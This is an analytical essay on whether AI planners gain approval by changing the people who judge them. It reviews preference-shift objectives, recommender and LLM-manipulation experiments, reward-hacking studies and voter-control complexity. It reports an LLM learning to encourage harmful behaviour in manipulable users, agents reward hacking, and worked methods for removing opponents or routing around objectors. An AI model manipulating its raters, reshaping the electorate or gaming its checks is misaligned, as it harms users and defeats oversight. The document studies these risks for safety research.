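If Bob judges each step as it happens, the AI loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every step after that, so influencing him raises its total only over three steps or more. If only his final opinion counts, influencing him raises the total even over one step, because he no longer objects by the time he gives it. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come closest to the step-by-step standard. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to judging by final opinions, since people rate an answer after it has affected them.

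Judging the AI by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out as ordinary Bob. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI does best by keeping him one and pulling him back if he ever changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the AI on his current preferences from time to time may not help, because once Bob is locked in, his preferences will still be the same.

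Serving someone's initial preferences can even give an AI a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he dislikes at every step.

### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI whose user can change:

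| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks preferences in |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Rules out improving on that path, and can still reward influence |
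| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often allows little beyond inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, about the next step only | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and weakens the AI |
| Privileged | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each of which must find the AI's conduct at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

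They find that every objective either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. ParetoUD leaves Bob alone, but only because nothing except inaction satisfies both versions of him.

A general solution is hard to find partly because good and bad influence can look the same in the model. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, whose case has the same numbers as Bob's. She is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the numbers can give both answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly distinguishes legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones, and concludes that designers need to understand what caused a change before deciding whether an AI should follow it.

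### From one changing person to a changing population

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe a group, using the group's combined preferences in place of one person's. Suppose we treat the town as one person whose opinion is the share of residents who approve. The 25 departures then change that person's approval of the road from 45% to 60%. Counting whoever lives in the town on voting day is therefore like judging by final preferences, and it gives the planner a reason to change who lives there.

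Counting only the original residents would exclude newcomers and children who grow up in the town, however long the road lasted. The natural-shifts objective corresponds to counting the baseline population, which changes over time but not because of the planner.

A long time horizon can also make changing who approves more worthwhile, as it can for changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove that influencing a person is optimal over a long enough horizon if the changed person would give a higher long-run average score than the unchanged one ever could. The proof covers cases with two possible sets of preferences, predictable effects and irreversible change. In the town, 25 departures might not be worthwhile for one vote, but they might be for a planner that expects to need approval every year.

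However, reshaping a population is easier to check than persuading a person, provided someone has kept a record of who was in it. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, nobody can ask the earlier Bob what he thinks. But an auditor could find the 25 residents who left the town and ask them about the road, which most of them probably still oppose.

A safeguard designed for individuals, however, could completely miss a planner reshaping the population. The constrained real-time objective requires each person's preferences to develop as they would have without the AI. A planner that moved opponents out of town without changing anyone's mind would satisfy that requirement for every individual. Designers would have to apply the requirement to the town's combined opinion to catch this.

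Adding up scores is also harder to defend for a population than for one person. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers already dispute whether one person's later satisfaction can make up for earlier dissatisfaction. In a town, the newcomer who enjoys the road and the former resident who lost her home are different people, so the benefit doesn't go to the person who was harmed.

ParetoUD becomes even stricter because almost anyone could move to the town, whereas Bob has only two possible states. If every possible resident had to find a plan at least as good as inaction, hardly any plan would pass.

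### Plans that need different people's consent at each step

Large projects often need different people's consent for different actions, which gives a planner another way to choose whom it asks. Amornbunchornvej (2026), in *Collective Counterfactual Planning*, models projects such as building a house, where electricians and plumbers each agree to their own part of the work. Every action has a *required coalition*, the people who must all take part in and consent to that action. They consent to individual actions, not to the plan as a whole.

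In the model, people consent to whatever they understand well enough. An action is an arrow *v* in a space of possible changes, and person *j* can picture only some of the directions in that space. If *P*<sub>j</sub>*v* is the part of the arrow that person *j* can picture, then she consents when

$$\frac{\lVert P_j v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2} \ge \tau_j$$

where τ<sub>j</sub> is her personal threshold.

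A planner can get around an objector under these rules. Suppose a crane has to move a load two metres north. Moving it due north requires Carla's consent, and she refuses. Moving it north-east requires only Ana's consent, and north-west only Ben's. If the crane moves the load about 1.41 metres in each of those directions, the load ends up two metres north without Carla's consent. The plan is valid in the model as long as Ana and Ben each understand their own diagonal and can check the result along it.

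Amornbunchornvej's planning method would find such a detour. It generates every plan up to a certain length, deletes those that a required person refuses, and returns one that passes a final check. Amornbunchornvej proves that such a search, if complete and exact, returns a valid plan whenever one exists within that length. So if the only valid plans avoid Carla, the method returns one of them.

In another version of the model, people judge the total change so far instead of the next action. Each version allows some projects that the other blocks. Judging the total may not protect Carla from a detour, because Amornbunchornvej proves that her judgment restricts the project only at steps that require her consent. She has a say over the final result only if the last step requires her consent, and over the whole project only if every step does. A planner could therefore get her consent early,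 while the total change is still acceptable to her, and finish without her.

The order of steps can decide the outcome even when the steps stay the same. In one of Amornbunchornvej's examples, a person with a threshold of 0.8 judges the total change. If she judges it before two colleagues do their part, it scores about 0.92 and she consents. Afterwards, it scores about 0.48 and she refuses, because their work lies in directions she can't picture.

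A planner may leave people out of a step for reasons other than avoiding their objections. As a coalition grows, fewer actions are intelligible to everyone in it, and Amornbunchornvej proves that some goals can be reached only if at least one step leaves somebody out. An auditor who found that a plan never needed Carla's consent would still have to work out whether the planner chose the plan for that reason.

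The model also leaves out most of what makes real objectors difficult. Everyone in it is truthful, shares the same goal and consents mechanically, so people refuse only when they don't understand an action, never because they oppose the project. The required coalitions are fixed, so the planner can choose among actions but can't change whose consent an action needs.

If people could act strategically, Carla might refuse a harmless early step to keep her influence over later ones, or persuade Ben to refuse his diagonal. Either refusal would make the detour harder. But a strategic planner could also split the work into smaller actions, or describe an action so that it no longer falls under Carla's responsibility.

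## Do trained systems change who judges them?

A planner can have an incentive to change who approves and still never act on it. To test whether it does, researchers could give an AI system a plan that is a few approvals short, along with some power over who votes. They could then run the same system again but count the votes of the baseline population, so that changing who votes gains it nothing. If the system changes more of the voters in the first run, it is probably doing so to win approval. No published study seems to have run this exact test, but several have run part of it, mostly with simulated users in place of voters.

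### A recommender that gains when users leave

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) came closest to studying this question in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They consider a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. The town's planner has a similar choice between improving the road and changing the residents, although the recommender's users never vote.

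An incentive is *present*, in their terms, if the behaviour would raise the system's score. Training *reveals* the incentive if a system with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hides* it otherwise. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, driving users away may raise a recommender's score, but a recommender that learns only from the current click may never learn to do it, because the gain comes later.

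Krueger and colleagues built two *unit tests*, problems so simple that a system should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In one, the system predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. The system can therefore accept a larger error now to make its next prediction easier.

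The other test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. If the agent cooperates, it loses half a point in the current round and gains a whole point in the next, much as a housing grant costs the planner something now and makes a later vote easier to win. The researchers set the agent to value only the current round, so it should never cooperate.

With ordinary training, systems almost never pursued the later gain in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel, compares them regularly, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's reward still covered only the current round. But a learner that cooperated had often cooperated in the previous round too, so it could score well in the comparison and be copied. Large populations often ended up cooperating, especially when the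 comparisons were frequent.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also led to lasting cooperation without this kind of selection in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point the researchers had chosen to make this possible.

These results point to a risk for methods such as MONA, which rely on short horizons to remove an agent's incentive to control the future. Suppose a developer trains every version of a model on immediate rewards, but keeps whichever version has the highest approval a month later. This selects for results over a much longer horizon than the training covers, and could leave the developer with a model that changes its users.

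Krueger and colleagues also simulated the recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users came back more often if they liked the top article, and seeing an article made them more interested in others like it. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The researchers had built this drift into the simulation, so the informative result is that its speed depended on the training method. The audience changed faster when the researchers compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and copied the most accurate.

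Some of that speed could come from better recommendations, since population-based training also raised accuracy sooner. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger changes in the audience when accuracy was above 60%, but with smaller changes when accuracy was low. It seems that only fairly good recommenders could exploit the incentive, which suggests that better ones might exploit it more.

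### Where context swapping worked and where it failed

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice in one copy, the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent comparisons, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

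Context swapping did not work for the recommender. With population-based training, swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed. Without that training, swapping mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies become less alike as their audiences change, so the best recommendations in one copy are no longer the best in another.

The equivalent for planners would be to rotate them among towns, so that none holds a vote in a town whose population it has changed. Real towns differ from the start, so this could run into the same problem as the recommender. Rotation also works only if no planner's objective includes another's success. If they shared an objective, as copies of one model might, each would still gain from a vote that its successor won.

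### Users who leave of their own accord

A population can also change in a system's favour when nothing in the training selects for it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service that developers keep retraining on data from its current users. If group *k* has λ<sub>k</sub> users and the service's average error for them is *R*<sub>k</sub>, the expected size of the group in the next round is

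$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as errors rise, and *b*<sub>k</sub> is the number of newcomers. A small group has little effect on the average error, so training tends to neglect it. More of its members then leave, and the next version of the service neglects the group even more.

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that a service's overall accuracy can improve when dissatisfied users leave, because the group it serves badly makes up a shrinking share of its users. For example, suppose a service satisfies 90% of its 800 majority users and 40% of its 200 minority users, which is 80% overall. If every dissatisfied user leaves and nobody joins, 720 majority and 80 minority users remain. If the service satisfies the same share of each group as before, its overall figure rises to 85%,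 although it hasn't improved for anyone. It would now meet a rule that required approval from 85% of current users.

The groups don't have to be unequal at the start. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups were the same size and the service was about equally accurate for both. Random differences led it to favour one group, and after 500 rounds hardly any data came from the other. The researchers prevented this with a training method that gives extra weight to the cases with the largest errors, without needing to know who belongs to which group. Accuracy for the smaller group then stayed at about 80%.

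They also collected 1,000 responses from online workers, who copied tweets using an autocomplete tool and said whether they would keep using it. Among workers who copied tweets in African-American English, the alternative training raised the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. The researchers then simulated who would leave, so this is evidence about what people said they would do.

In this model, people leave as a side effect of the training, not as a means to a better score. In any given round, the training would select the same service even if nobody could leave. An auditor looking for an incentive to drive people away would find none, but the approval figure would still be misleading.

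### Targeting users and choosing them

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, the model played a therapist to people tempted to drink, gamble or steal. Some users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior and to behave properly with everyone else.

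In that experiment, the users' profiles contained hints about who was gullible or too dependent on the therapist. When the groups differed only in an arbitrary trait, their favourite colour, the model still learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another version, half the users were manipulable but all the conversations began identically, so the model had to identify the manipulable users as it talked to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

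The model could not change who rated it by recruiting people who would like it or removing people who wouldn't, so it adapted its behaviour to each judge. This kind of persuasion is limited by the number of people who are open to it. If 2% of a town of 100 were, manipulating all of them would raise approvals from 45 to 47 at most. A planner that removes opponents can succeed even if no one is gullible, provided it knows who is opposed and what would get them to leave.

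Both methods depend on predicting how people will judge the system, which the model evidently learned to do. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target than users, because a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it. Hiding voters' identities from a planner would probably make it harder to reshape the electorate for the same reason, although the planner might only need to know how each neighbourhood leans.

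### What happened when a system neglected one voter

Koster and colleagues gave their vote-winning AI a fixed electorate, so their experiment can't show whether it would have changed who voted. But they also trained a rival system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and in unequal groups it largely neglected one of its four voters.

In those groups, one player received ten coins each round and the other three received fewer. The rival system paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who held three quarters of the votes. But the rich player soon stopped contributing to the common fund, which left everyone worse off. Across all the groups, 57.2% of real players preferred the original AI's rule.

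In the most unequal groups, the rich player had 10 of the 16 coins. Removing that player would have removed most of the money available for the fund, so even a system that could choose its voters might have done better to keep all four. Similarly, a planner that drives out opponents may lose their taxes or skills, which would count against the plan if the planner's objective depends on them.

### Agents that can add or remove voters

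*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested language-model agents that had formal power over group membership. Groups of five agents shared a simulated fishery and governed it by majority vote. They wrote their laws as short computer programs, and a law could permanently remove an agent from the group. Agents built on eight different models made 2,171 proposals in the main runs. In 16.9% of these proposals, the preview named an agent to be removed, but only 1.6% of those removal proposals passed.

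Agents were much more willing to approve a removal that would happen later. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and changed only when it took effect, which also changed what the preview showed. Agents approved the law 8.3% of the time when it took effect at once and the preview named the agent who would be removed, and 54.7% of the time when the removal was deferred and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the agents mentioned the removal when they explained their votes on the deferred version, so most of them had understood the law.

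If people reacted in the same way, a planner could exploit it. Residents might approve a rule that takes the vote from anyone who spends 60 days away from town, since it doesn't name anyone. Long afterwards, the planner could offer its opponents grants to live elsewhere, and those who accepted would lose their vote.

Rehm's agents had a different motive, however. Removing a member left more fish for the rest, and when Rehm gave the group a reserve to share out, proposals to remove members almost disappeared. The experiment therefore shows agents changing the electorate to save resources, but provides little evidence about whether they would do it to win a vote.

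*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Agents at the town hall could create or delete an agent if 70% approved. No town gained a member, and the only serious attempt to add one came from a town where most of the agents had died. Its agents approved a newcomer called Lux and published a letter of welcome, but Lux never appeared. According to the letter, a fourth member would help the group cope with faulty members, so here too the aim was survival.

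Agents in the towns may also have had little reason to change the voters. In the town where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 98% of votes were in favour, so proposals would rarely have failed. And because only agents at the town hall could vote, a proposer without enough votes could have waited until its opponents were elsewhere, which would have been easier than creating or deleting agents.

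Neither experiment gave an agent a plan that could pass only if the set of voters changed. No other experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with voters, raters or a review panel.

Research on *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended, provides indirect evidence. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57% of runs. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reports it in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts at tasks without planted shortcuts. The second paper's definition of reward hacking includes editing the tests that determine whether the agent has succeeded, which is roughly equivalent to replacing the judges. The studies used different tasks and agents, but they suggest that agents often take a readily available shortcut and rarely find one in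 ordinary work. A planner with a tool for offering housing grants might be closer to the first situation.

### What the older experiments say about current models

| Study | Could the judges change? | Did the system gain from the change? | How directly it shows reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Yes, simulated users came and went | Yes, in accuracy | Most directly, but without a vote |
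| Hashimoto and colleagues | Yes, dissatisfied users left | Overall accuracy can rise, but the training did not aim for this | Partly, as a side effect |
| Rehm | Yes, by majority vote | Yes, in fish | Partly, with a different motive |
| Akkil and colleagues | Yes, by a 70% vote | No newcomer ever arrived | Weakly |
| Williams and colleagues | No | Not applicable | Indirectly, through targeting |
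| Koster and colleagues | No | Not applicable | Not at all |

The most direct evidence comes from very simple systems. In Krueger and colleagues' repeated game, the whole agent was a single adjustable number, and their recommender was a small network with one hidden layer. Neither could have understood what a voter is, but the lesson about training doesn't depend on that. If developers select systems by a score that improves when the population changes, they may end up with systems that change the population, even if no single reward encourages it. This could also apply to a large language model.

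The remedies may work less well on current language models. These simple learners could find a strategy only by stumbling on it and scoring higher, so context swapping could stop them by giving the benefit to another learner. A current language model could read the approval rule, work out that 25 departures would satisfy it, and suggest them the first time anyone asked for a plan. Context swapping and short-horizon rewards don't prevent this because they affect only what a system learns from its score.

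Unlike the 2020 recommender, a current model can also recognise that moving opponents away is wrong and refuse to do it, but it is unclear how reliably it would. When Rehm asked agents to vote on removing a named member, they reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots. Yet when fish were scarcest, agents approved their own removal 2.5% of the time when given a note to act in their own interest, and 91% of the time when given a reminder of their duty to the community.

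## How hard is it to work out which voters to add or remove?

It is easy to work out which opponents to move out of town to get a single plan approved, though some related calculations are very hard. When 45 of 100 residents approve and the rule requires 60%, 25 opponents have to leave. There are about 3 quadrillion ways to choose 25 people from the 55 who object, but the planner doesn't have to check every group to find the cheapest one to move. Computer scientists have studied such problems since 1992 under the name *voter control*, which means changing an election's result by adding, deleting or dividing up voters. Many of them hoped that the difficulty of the calculations would prevent such attempts.

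### What makes a problem hard

A computer that checked a billion groups a second would need about five weeks to check the town's 3 quadrillion. In a town twice the size, with 50 people to choose from 110 opponents, it would need about 2 quadrillion years. By contrast, doubling the list of opponents only slightly more than doubles the work of sorting them by price. Computer scientists count a problem as easy if some method solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.

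For many problems, nobody knows such a method, even though a proposed answer is quick to check. Problems whose answers are quick to check form a class called NP. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP.

Whether all these problems can be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described it in late November as a major unsolved question. On the same day, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported rumours of unpublished AI results in mathematics and warned what would be at risk if AI solved P versus NP. A practical polynomial-time method for any one NP-complete problem would remove every protection that relies on NP-hardness.

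### Controlling an election

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick started this field with *How hard is it to control an election?* (1992). They imagined an election run by a chair who knows how everyone will vote and wants a particular candidate to be the only winner. *Constructive control by adding voters* is the problem of deciding whether the chair can achieve this by registering at most *k* people from a list of unregistered voters. In *constructive control by deleting voters*, the chair instead removes at most *k* registered voters.

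In *Anyone but Him* (2005), Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe added *destructive control*, in which the chair only wants to stop a particular candidate from being the sole winner. They kept the labels that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had introduced. A voting rule is *immune* to a type of control if that control can never change the result in the way the chair wants. If control is sometimes possible, the rule is *vulnerable* when a polynomial-time method can tell whether it is possible in a given election, and *resistant* when that question is NP-complete. Researchers still use this framework, for example in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026).

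The results for adding voters and for deleting them are the same under three well-known rules:

| Voting rule | Who wins | Making a candidate win | Stopping a candidate from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first choices | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Condorcet | The candidate who beats each rival head to head, if there is one | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Approval | The candidate whom the most voters approve | Resistant | Vulnerable |

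Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved the constructive results for plurality and Condorcet voting, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved the other four.

Stopping a candidate from winning is easier than making one win, because only one rival has to catch up. Under approval voting, the chair finds the rival closest behind the leader and deletes voters who approve of the leader but not of that rival until the two are tied. To make a candidate win, the chair has to get every rival behind that candidate at once, and a change that holds one rival back may help another.

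### How a proof of hardness works

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers usually show that a known NP-hard problem can be translated into it, so that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the known one. For approval voting, Hemaspaandra and colleagues start from *exact cover by three-sets*. Suppose a teacher has nine children and a list of trios who get on well. Can she pick three trios from the list so that every child is in exactly one? Trial and error would work for nine children, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every class size.

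In the election version of the puzzle, the candidates are the nine children and Wendy, whom the chair wants to win. One registered voter approves of all nine children but not of Wendy. Each trio on the teacher's list becomes an unregistered voter who approves of Wendy and the three children in that trio. The chair may register up to three of these voters.

If the chair registers three new voters, Wendy has three approvals. Every child starts with one, so a child who gained two more would tie with her. The new voters give nine approvals in total to the nine children, so Wendy is the only winner exactly when each child gains one, which means the three trios cover the class without overlapping. Registering fewer voters can't work, because with two new voters Wendy has two approvals and so does at least one child. For a class of 3*k* children, the construction needs *k* − 2 already registered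 voters and a limit of *k* additions.

The election is hard to control because every voter who helps Wendy also helps three of her rivals. A similar construction shows that deleting voters is hard. All the candidates start with the same number of approvals, and the chair has to find *k* voters whose removal takes at least one approval from every rival.

### One plan is much easier than many candidates

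Under the threshold rules that Dong and colleagues describe, society judges each option separately. The road plan only has to reach the threshold, and approvals for other projects don't count against it.

Suppose the opponents would cost *c*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>2</sub> ≤ … to remove, from the cheapest upwards. Let *k* be the number of departures the plan needs, which is 25 in the town. If each person has one vote and a separate price, the cheapest way to get the plan through is to remove the first *k* opponents on the list, at a total cost of

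$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k$$

Removing a supporter never raises the share who approve, so the lowest-cost way to pass the plan is to remove only opponents. The plan then passes exactly when at least *k* opponents leave. Removing any group of *k* or more opponents costs at least as much as removing the *k* with the lowest costs, so removing those *k* is optimal.

So the planner can sort 55 prices and take the lowest 25 instead of searching 3 quadrillion groups. The same argument shows that a planner adding supporters should start with the cheapest. A yes-or-no vote at 50% is a plurality election between two candidates. *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues, 2017) notes that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed that a simple greedy method controls plurality elections in linear time.

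Combining removals with additions is hardly any harder. For each number of departures from 0 to 25, the planner works out how many arrivals it would also need, adds up the costs of the cheapest departures and arrivals, and compares the 26 totals. With 10 departures, for example, it would need 23 arrivals. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2011) studies attackers who can add voters, delete voters, bribe voters and change the list of candidates all at once. It proves that a polynomial-time method can plan the best combined attack under several voting rules, but it also identifies a rule under which attacks that are easy to plan separately are hard to plan together.

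Designers therefore can't rely on approval voting's "resistance" to control to protect an approval constraint on a single plan, because that resistance depends on there being rival candidates and the plan has none.

### What makes the problem hard again

The two-line proof fails if some people count for more than others, as they do under Farzulla's rule, which weights people by their stake. Suppose opponents holding at least 10 units of stake in total have to leave. One opponent holds 10 units and would leave for a payment of 11, while two others hold 6 units each and would leave for 6 each. A planner that starts with the lowest price, or with the lowest price per unit, pays the two smaller holders 12 in total, when paying the largest holder 11 would have been enough.

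If opponent *i* has weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and costs *c*<sub>i</sub> to remove, and approvers hold *S* of the total weight *N*, the planner wants the group *G* of opponents that

$$\text{minimises } \sum_{i \in G} c_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in G} w_i \ge \frac{tN - S}{t}$$

This is an NP-hard version of the *knapsack problem*, which is to find the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. To see why it is NP-hard, suppose each opponent's price equals their stake. The planner can then remove at least 1,000 units of stake for at most 1,000 if and only if some opponents' stakes add up to exactly 1,000. Deciding whether they do is a standard NP-complete problem.

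Weights alone don't cause this difficulty. If all opponents are equally hard to remove, the planner should start with the heaviest. *Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) proved that this approach also works with several candidates, if their number is fixed and every voter approves of the same number of them. The method groups voters with identical approvals and takes the heaviest from each group. The paper's model limits the number of voters the chair can add or remove, not their total weight.

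With three candidates, however, weights can be enough to make the problem hard under a different rule, Borda, which gives a voter's first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0 points. Suppose the chair's candidate is 1,000 points behind one rival and 1,000 ahead of another, and each unit of weight the chair adds shrinks both gaps by a point. The chair's candidate ties with both rivals, and so shares the win, only if the added voters' weights total exactly 1,000. Faliszewski and colleagues use this construction to prove that the problem is NP-complete. This conflict never arises with a single plan, because removing more opponents never hurts the plan.

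Even the knapsack version gives little protection. A planner can build a table of the easiest way to remove at least 1 unit of stake, at least 2, and so on up to its target, updating the table for each opponent. With 55 opponents and 10,000 units to remove, that takes about 550,000 simple steps. The method is slow only when the weights are very large numbers that can't be rounded. Very unequal weights may help the planner by leaving it fewer people to consider. Under the wealth-weighted voting that Sweden introduced in 1866, the richest members of some rural communities had up to 5,000 votes, and in a tenth of districts three voters could decide the result.

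### When people move in groups

People sometimes come and go in groups. If a mill closes, its workers may leave town with their families. Kellerhals and colleagues study voters who come in such *bundles*, where adding or deleting one voter also adds or deletes everyone associated with that voter.

When bundles don't overlap and the vote is on one plan, choosing which to remove is fairly easy. Under a 60% rule, removing an opponent narrows the gap by 0.6 approvals and removing a supporter widens it by 0.4, so each bundle has a fixed value. If all bundles cost the same, the planner removes the most valuable first. If their costs differ, it faces the knapsack problem again.

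Overlapping bundles are much harder, because the value of one depends on which others the planner has chosen. For example, a mill worker married to a teacher might leave with their spouse if either the mill or the school closed, so closing both would have no more effect on the couple than closing one. Under unanimity, the planner would need to find the smallest set of closures that drives out every opponent. This is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard.

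Kellerhals and colleagues prove that control can be hard even with two candidates and no more than three voters in any bundle. Hard here means that the running time presumably has to include the size of the electorate raised to a power that grows with the number of bundles the chair uses. If the bundles are this small and also symmetric, meaning that whenever one voter brings another, the second also brings the first, the two-candidate problem is easy. The hardness result also matters little for a planner that needs only a few bundles. It could test every choice of three closures from a list of 50 by checking 19,600 combinations.

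People often hear about online polls from friends who share them. In *Voter Participation Control in Online Polls*, De, Dey and Sanyal (2025) study how someone could control who takes part in a poll on a social network. They report NP-hardness results and algorithms for special cases. These results are relevant to a planner that gets approval by choosing whom to ask.

### Several plans and several districts

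A planner may need the same residents to approve several plans, and a newcomer who supports one may oppose another. Suppose nine plans each need one more approval to reach a required absolute number, and every possible newcomer approves of exactly three plans. The planner has to work out whether any three newcomers could get all nine plans approved. This is the teacher's puzzle with plans in place of children. With 3*k* plans and *k* newcomers, the problem is NP-complete, even though it would be trivial for any single plan.

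Elections for several seats are hard for much the same reason. *A Broader Picture of the Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2008) describes a chair who values each possible winner differently and wants the winners' total value to be high. Working out which voters to add is NP-complete if each voter can support several candidates, as under approval voting, but takes polynomial time if each voter supports only one.

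The problem is hard only when there are many plans. With three plans, residents fall into eight groups according to which ones they approve, and the planner would never remove anyone who approves of all three. It has to decide how many people to remove from each of the other seven groups, starting with those who are cheapest to remove. For up to 25 removals, there are about 3.4 million combinations, which a laptop can check quickly.

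Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, finds a similar pattern for the *successive procedure*, which many European parliaments use. Members consider proposals in a fixed order and adopt the first that a majority prefers to all the later ones. Working out which voters to delete to get a chosen proposal adopted is hard if it comes last on a long agenda, but manageable if only a few proposals come before it.

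Districts don't necessarily make the problem hard either. Suppose a plan needs 60% support in most of a region's districts. In each district, the planner can start with the opponents who are easiest to remove and work out how much effort it would take to reach 60%. It can then choose the districts that take the least effort. If some districts count for more than others, as states do in the US Electoral College, choosing among them becomes a knapsack problem.

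A planner that can draw the boundaries may not need anyone to leave. If it could assign residents freely to five districts of 20, it could put 12 of the town's 45 approvers in each of three districts, giving the road exactly 60% approval in three of the five. Real boundaries usually have to follow geography, and finding the best map can then be NP-hard.

The difficulty can depend on exact rules, such as how ties are handled. Hemaspaandra and colleagues consider a chair who splits voters into two committees, each of which nominates candidates for a final vote by everyone. Under plurality voting, the chair can easily work out which split gives the desired result if a tie in a committee eliminates all the tied candidates, because each committee then nominates at most one. If all the tied candidates go through, so many combinations are possible that the problem becomes NP-complete.

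### Does hardness protect real elections?

If a problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time method solves every case unless P equals NP, but most cases could still be easy. Rothe and Schend (2018), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, tested this with Bucklin and fallback voting, where adding and deleting voters are both NP-hard. In *Bucklin voting*, officials count first choices, then add second choices, and so on until some candidate has a majority. *Fallback voting* works the same way, except that voters rank only the candidates they approve of.

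For each case, Rothe and Schend generated 18,000 elections with between 4 and 128 voters and as many candidates. Their program could add or delete voters, up to a third of the number registered. It tried the most promising voters first, tried others if that failed, and stopped after ten minutes. In half the cases every ranking was equally likely, and in the other half about two thirds of voters belonged to one of two mainstreams with shared views.

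| Rule and type of control | Undecided, random votes | Undecided, two mainstreams | Highest success rate at any size, random votes | Highest success rate at any size, two mainstreams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucklin, adding | 11% | 6% | 99% | 41% |
| Bucklin, deleting | 11% | 7% | 100% | 42% |
| Fallback, adding | 13% | 13% | 99% | 41% |
| Fallback, deleting | 16% | 12% | 97% | 39% |

The program settled between 84% and 94% of elections in each case, on an ordinary desktop computer. Rothe and Schend conclude that control is often feasible in practice. They suggest that the intricate elections used in hardness proofs rarely arise at random.

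However, the program often settled an election by proving that control was impossible. When voters had shared views, it found a way to control the election in fewer than half of cases at every size, even with so many voters to add or delete. The averages also include many tiny elections. When adding or deleting voters, the program mostly ran out of time on elections with more than 32 voters. Only a third of the elections were that large, so its failure rate on them must have been much higher than the average. These experiments are good evidence that small elections are easy to control when control is possible at all, but weaker evidence about elections as large as a city's.

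A planner also doesn't need the cheapest solution. In the earlier plan A example, the planner could have spent 6% more on departures and still gained. Fast methods can come within 1% of the best answer to a knapsack problem. For overlapping bundles, a planner can repeatedly choose the closure that drives out the most remaining opponents, but this method has a weaker guarantee. With 55 opponents and a unanimity rule, it could take up to about 4.6 times as many closures as necessary, though it usually does much better.

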